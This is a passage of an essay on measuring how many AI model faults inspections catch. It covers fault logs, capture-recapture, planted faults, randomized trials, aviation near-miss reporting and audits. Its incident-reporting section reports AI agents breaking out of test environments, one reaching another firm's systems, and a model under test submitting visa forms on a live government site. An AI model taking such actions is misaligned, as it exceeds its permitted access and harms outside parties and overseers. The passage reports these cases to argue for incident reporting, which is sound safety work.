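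Better AI investigators could make more use of noisy tools, but they could also make some tools unnecessary. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases where a natural-language autoencoder had suggested why a model behaved oddly. They gave two older Claude models only a description of each behaviour and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. As investigators improve, they could therefore detect more faults overall while gaining less from reading a model's internal activity.

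## Which records would show what inspection catches?

Experiments with planted faults show how often inspectors find them. To learn how many real faults inspectors catch, someone has to record what happens in ordinary reviews. No developer appears to publish such a record, although it could be simple.

### A log of every fault

The minimum is a log with an entry for each fault that comes to light before launch or within a fixed period afterwards. The entry gives the method that found the fault, what else would have found it, how severe it was, and what the developer decided to do. Suppose a bank logs a year's worth of new models and follows each one for 18 months after launch, with these invented results:

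| What happened | Faults |
|---|---|
| Explanation method found the fault, bank fixed it | 12 |
| Explanation method found the fault, bank launched anyway | 4 |
| Another check found the fault, bank fixed it | 20 |
| Fault came to light after launch, in an inspected model | 6 |
| Fault came to light after launch, in a model nobody had inspected | 8 |

The bank made 12 catches and let 18 faults escape (4 + 6 + 8), so its detection share is 12 out of 30, or 40%. The 20 faults that other checks removed are neither catches nor escapes.

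To count the marginal catches, the bank keeps the faulty version of each model and runs its other checks on it. If those checks find 7 of the 12 faults, the other 5 are marginal catches, and without the explanation method 23 faults would have escaped instead of 18. The severity entries might show that only one of those 5 mattered much.

The log also records why each fault escaped. Managers overruled the inspectors on 4 faults, the inspectors missed 6, and 8 were in models that nobody inspected. A regulator considering compulsory inspection could see that it would have stopped at most those 8.

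This breakdown requires a list of the checks the bank ran on every model, including checks that found nothing. The bank should also record false alarms, because an inspector who has the team delete ten useful inputs for every real fault found may not be worth having.

The hardest entry to fill in is what else would have found the fault. People who know about a fault tend to think anyone would have spotted it, so rerunning the other checks is much better than asking the team. The follow-up period should also be long enough to include slow discoveries, such as the address variable in the invented loan model.

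A complete log removes the bias caused by unequal publication, because it includes faults such as a deleted column even if no newspaper would report them. It still omits faults that nobody notices, so the detection share will be somewhat too high. A firm could also inflate its figure by recording one flaw that affects five inputs as five catches, or by treating a customer's complaint as a feature request. Fixed definitions would help, as would requiring staff to log each fault before repairing it. The firm's lawyers may still object to keeping a dated record of every fault its staff knew about.

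Ordinary software companies often lack records this good. Kläs, Nakao and colleagues wrote in *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2008) that few companies had data on more than 100 inspections of software requirements, and that many relied on expert opinion alone to plan their checks. The files Amsterdam released about Smart Check are perhaps the nearest public equivalent for AI, but they cover only one model.

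### Estimating the faults nobody found

A log can't list faults that everyone missed, but comparing two independent inspections of the same models can give a rough estimate of how many there are. The method, capture-recapture, comes from ecology. A biologist nets some fish, tags them, releases them, and later nets some more. If half of the second catch has tags, the first netting probably took about half the fish in the lake.

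Suppose a team using explanation methods finds 12 faults in a set of models, a team using outcome tests finds 15, and 6 faults are on both lists. The outcome team found 6 of the explanation team's 12 faults, which is half. If it also found half of all the faults, there must be 30:

12 × 15 / 6 = 30

Together the teams found 21 different faults (12 + 15 − 6), so an estimated 9 remain. The explanation team found about 40% of the estimated total and the outcome team about 50%. The explanation team found 6 faults that the outcome team missed. These are what its methods added to the outcome tests, and they can be counted without an estimate.

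One team's list of faults isn't enough to show what share of faults inspection catches. An inspector who finds an average of four faults per model may be finding 80% of five faults or 10% of forty. Gadrich and Katriel (2017) show in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* that if the inspector's success rate is unknown, no amount of data from that inspector alone can distinguish these possibilities.

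The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. One fewer shared fault would raise it from 30 to 36, and one more would lower it to about 26. Kläs and colleagues report that suitable estimates need at least four inspectors, which is a lot to ask of a bank's validation team.

A bigger problem is that the calculation assumes the two teams find faults independently. In the earlier example, an accuracy test and an inspector each found 50 of 100 faults. If the same faults are easy for both, both might find the same 41, and the estimated total would be 50 × 50 / 41, or about 61. Together they have found 59, so the bank would conclude that about 2 remain when the real number is 41.

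If the faults that are easy for the inspector to find are hard for the test to find, the two lists share only 9 faults, and the estimate rises to 278. The bank would then search for 187 more faults when only 9 are left.

Explanation methods and outcome tests probably find different kinds of fault, as the pneumonia and Amsterdam cases suggest, which would make the estimate too high. But some faults may be invisible to both teams, which would make it too low. If the models in the first example had another 40 faults that neither team could find, the counts would still be 12, 15 and 6, and the estimate would still be 30, although the true total would be 70. Estimating each kind of fault separately would reduce the overestimate but wouldn't account for faults that neither team can find.

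The teams could easily cheat by comparing notes. If the explanation team copied another 6 faults from the outcome team's list, it would have 18 faults, 12 of them shared. The estimated total would fall to 22.5, and only one or two faults would appear to be unfound instead of 9.

Gadrich and Katriel found a version that might suit a regulator, because it needs only the number of faults each inspector found in each model. Nobody has to match the two lists, so a bank could send in counts without describing any fault. The method uses the extent to which the counts rise and fall together:

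average faults per model = (inspector A's average × inspector B's average) / covariance of their counts

This requires more data. In simulations with 100 items, an average of 10 defects in each, and inspectors who found 40% and 70% of them, the estimates were typically off by about 2.5 defects. The formula also assumes that the number of defects differs between models only by chance. If some models are much more complicated than others, both inspectors will find more defects in those, and the estimate will be too low.

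Software testers have used capture-recapture widely, but nobody seems to have published an example that used it to compare explanation methods with outcome tests on real AI models.

### Planting faults in real reviews

A firm can also plant faults in the models its validators are about to review. Someone outside the validation team chooses the models, adds the faults, keeps a sealed list of them, and removes them before launch. If the validators find 8 of 20 planted faults, their success rate is 40%. If they also find 12 real faults in the same models, and real faults are about as hard to find as planted ones, the models probably had 30 real faults. The arithmetic is the same as in capture-recapture, with the sealed list in place of the second team's findings.

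Live reviews are more realistic than laboratory tests because the validators work with their usual colleagues and deadlines. The firm can also see whether managers act on a finding when doing so could delay a launch, which no laboratory test has measured.

The choice of faults still affects the result, as it did in the laboratory. A firm that wants a high score can plant crude faults or tell validators which month to be careful. An outside body could prevent some of this by choosing the faults and the dates. It would also have to make sure the firm removed every planted fault, since one left in place could harm customers.

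AI laboratories have run auditing games on models deliberately trained to misbehave. None appears to have published results from hiding faults in models that its staff believed were about to launch.

### Deciding by lot who gets the tool

If banks that use Shapley values have fewer scandals than banks that don't, the Shapley values might be the reason, or careful banks might simply buy more tools. A firm can remove this uncertainty by randomly choosing which review teams get the explanation method, while every team keeps its other checks. After launch, auditors who don't know which teams had the tool check all the models for faults the teams missed.

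The comparison measures the tool's net effect, so it includes any harm the tool does as well as the faults it catches. If reassuring charts lead managers to skip other checks, the teams that had the tool will miss more faults.

The main drawback is that the trial would need many models. Suppose an average of one serious fault per model gets past inspection without the tool and 0.7 with it, and that faults are spread at random. The trial would need about 150 models in each group, or 300 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level. The large international banks in the 2024 British survey had a median of 49 uses of AI, so about six of them would have to enter all their models. Planting faults in the models would give quicker results, because nobody would have to wait for customers to complain.

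Random assignment doesn't reveal faults that the auditors miss, though these should affect both groups in the same way if the auditors treat the groups alike. Teams without the tool could use it anyway, since LIME and SHAP are free, which would make the tool look less useful than it is. A vendor could run five trials and publish only the best one, so the firms should register the trial and its main measure beforehand.

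Researchers have randomized who sees explanations in experiments such as the one with hospital clinicians, but no one appears to have done this with teams that review models for launch.

### What aviation learned from near misses

All these designs need firms to cooperate, and firms have reasons to stay quiet about their faults. Aviation faced a similar problem with pilots. In October 1974, a United Airlines flight had an incident that foreshadowed the crash of TWA flight 514 two months later. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the airline had shared the warning only within the company.

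The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began its own reporting programme in 1975. It received no reports in six months, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The airline pilots' union told the FAA that someone else had to receive the reports. Pilots would have been confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA therefore asked the space agency NASA to collect and analyse the reports. According to an FAA circular that NASA quotes, the aim was to protect the reporter's anonymity and so increase the flow of information.

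NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since April 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send reports. Two analysts read each one within five working days, and an analyst may telephone the reporter with questions. Staff then remove everything that could identify the people involved and destroy the original.

The FAA also won't fine pilots or suspend their licences for unintentionally breaking a rule if they report it within 10 days. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and pilots lose it if the FAA has found them in violation during the previous five years.

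By the end of 2023, NASA had received 2,068,784 reports and sent 7,436 safety alerts. After one alert, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted X so that crews wouldn't mistake a closed area for one in use. NASA can't order such changes, so it has to persuade the airport or the FAA to make them.

The reports are much less useful for counting. The FAA warns that nobody investigates most of them, that many events go unreported, and that people generally shouldn't use the data to determine distributions or trends. Reports rose from about 400 a month in the early years to 8,841 a month in 2023, but flying did not become 22 times as dangerous. An AI version would have the same limitation. Inspectors' reports of the faults they caught and the tools they used would be much better evidence than a few famous stories, but they couldn't be used to calculate the share of faults that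 inspection catches.

Confidentiality reduces the bias from fear and trade secrecy, but not the bias from people choosing what to report. A bank could encourage staff to report flattering catches and leave out misses. A false report would also be hard to expose later, because the operator would have destroyed the original.

Collecting reports doesn't ensure that anyone uses them. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents, found 15,214 close encounters between helicopters and commercial aircraft near the airport from October 2021 to December 2024. According to FlightGlobal, the board's chair said the data came from a voluntary reporting system that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could have used at any time. The NTSB's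 *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) concludes that the FAA did not analyse the data sufficiently or act in time.

According to testimony reported by the Washington Examiner, the FAA had largely reviewed the encounters one at a time, checking whether anyone had broken a rule. The same witness said managers often discouraged staff from filing reports because reports made the facility look bad. A regulator that received confidential reports about AI models could repeat both mistakes.

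### Near-miss reports for AI in 2026

The reporting laws now in force mostly require companies to report incidents only after harm has occurred. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends extending them to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also proposes independent investigations of serious cases, rules about which data developers must preserve, and trials of legal protection for companies that report early and candidly, similar to the protection the FAA offers pilots who report.

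*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) came after several cases in which AI agents broke out of test environments. In one, OpenAI's agents got into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Californian officials said the breach didn't meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report. Matias and Zhang say that after it became public, developers quickly found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. So some incidents had gone unreported because nobody had looked for them. Matias and Zhang want independent incident reporting that also covers openly available models and the agents people build with them.

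In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live State Department website after a practice version of the form failed to load. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, writes that the White House's AI task force then asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a process for laboratories to report incidents. Federal agencies also published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents. But as of 30 November, companies were still deciding how, when and what to report about such breakouts, according to Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*.

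Even if all these plans succeed, they will produce records of what models did, mainly at a few large laboratories. Those records still wouldn't include the bank's collections column. A reporting system for faults caught by inspection would have to accept faults that never came close to hurting anyone, record which method found each one, and cover ordinary lenders, hospitals and public agencies. For banks, the aviation experience suggests that reports should go to someone other than the banking supervisor.

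### Letting auditors read the files

An auditor with access to a company's files can check how complete its fault log is without relying on what the company volunteers. Suppose the auditor draws 40 fixes at random from the bank's code repository and looks for each one in the fault log. If 10 are missing, the log probably covers about three-quarters of the fixes. The auditor can do the same with customers' complaints, to see whether faults that escaped inspection are more likely to be missing than faults that inspection caught.

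*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four levels of information that auditors might see. The most basic level is policies and organisation charts, the second is internal reports and system documentation, the third is staff interviews and incident records, and the fourth is the model's logs, code and evaluations. Checking a fault log would require at least the incident records, and probably the code. More access makes the audit better but increases the risk of leaks, so the paper suggests options such as a secure room, time limits, and different permissions for different auditors.

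A company might also replace a model before an auditor could establish that inspectors had missed a fault in it. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so an annual audit would cover about three releases.

Audits remove much of a company's power to choose which cases outsiders see, but they can't recover what nobody wrote down. A company that expects an audit may discuss awkward findings by telephone, or keep them under legal privilege. An auditor who wants to be hired again also has a reason not to question the company too hard.

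Some access of this kind already exists. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports drew on unpublished material, and other outside groups test models for particular dangers, such as hacking ability. But at the time they wrote, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outsiders checked companies' wider controls or whether companies followed their own safety frameworks. An American proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would put independent examiners inside AI companies, as the government does at major banks and nuclear plants. According to the proposal, outside researchers now typically step in only after something has gone wrong.

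### What the foiled plots showed

Researchers don't always have to wait for access. Erik Dahl, who studies intelligence at the Naval Postgraduate School, used public sources to collect cases of success in a field far more secretive than banking.

Investigators of major terrorist attacks nearly always find that the authorities had some warning. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many people concluded that the main problem was a failure to "connect the dots", and the US government reorganised its intelligence agencies accordingly. In the Belfer Center's *Preventing Terrorist Attacks* (2008), Dahl objected that this conclusion came mostly from studying attacks that had succeeded. Such studies can explain how intelligence fails, but they show little about what works.

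Dahl (2011), in *The Plots that Failed*, used press reports, government statements and court records to compile 176 unsuccessful plots against Americans from 1987 to 2010, because the standard databases were inadequate. The government's database left out failed and foiled attacks, and the Global Terrorism Database left out plots that the authorities had stopped before an attempt. The AI Incident Database similarly leaves out faults that developers fix before launch.

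The authorities or other outsiders had thwarted 128 of these plots. In 15 the attackers tried and failed, and in 9 they gave up. Dahl couldn't establish why the other 24 failed. Of the 89 plots thwarted within the United States, 66 involved informants, undercover agents or tips from the public, 11 involved intercepted communications, and 7 involved interrogations of detainees. In one well-known case, a shop assistant copying a customer's video to a DVD saw men firing what looked like automatic rifles and called the police. Dahl concluded that most plots fail because the authorities get precise information about a particular group, and that clever analysis of scattered clues matters much less.

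So adding the successes changed the apparent lesson. Something similar could happen with explanation methods, although the foiled plots don't show in which direction.

Dahl's collection has its own biases. A former CIA official quoted in the article says that what the public knows about intelligence successes "only scratches the surface". Governments also like to claim successes. In 2005 the White House listed ten serious plots it said the authorities had disrupted, and years later the public still knew little about several of them. Researchers at Syracuse University found that only about one in five cases against people identified as international terrorists had led to a conviction. AI companies could similarly exaggerate by describing odd heatmaps as evidence that they had prevented disasters.

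Dahl also admits that a collection of failed attacks alone can't show why those attacks failed and others succeeded, since police may have had informants close to the successful attackers too. Similarly, a list of 50 problems caught using Shapley values would be little evidence that the method helps if inspectors had used it just as often on the models that went on to fail.

A later project that Dahl worked on addressed this by coding all outcomes together. START's *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017) covers 121 plots from 1993 to 2017. The authorities or members of the public wholly or partly foiled 82% of them, and 15 succeeded completely. The 82% resembles a detection share, but undercover officers supplied fake weapons in some of the foiled plots. Some of those plots might never have advanced to that stage without the officers, so the figure may overstate police performance.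 A count of flaws caught in software would have the same problem if it included flaws in early drafts that nobody would have launched.

The two studies also differ on how plots were foiled. In START's data, informants and tips were the main reason that 46% of the foiled plots failed, and surveillance was the main reason for 36%, whereas Dahl found that human sources contributed in 74% of the thwarted domestic plots. One difference is that START includes only jihadist plots. START also names one main reason for each plot, while Dahl counted every method that contributed. Anyone keeping a fault log would have the same choice when a colleague's hunch leads an inspector to compute Shapley values. Listing every method that contributed would let readers count either way.

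Nobody seems to have compiled such a collection for AI. Researchers could begin with system cards, technical papers, court records and interviews in which companies remain anonymous, like those that revealed the cheek detector. They would need to code failures in the same way and note whether anybody had inspected each model. The collection would still depend on what companies chose to reveal, and they would be most likely to reveal the catches that made them look good.
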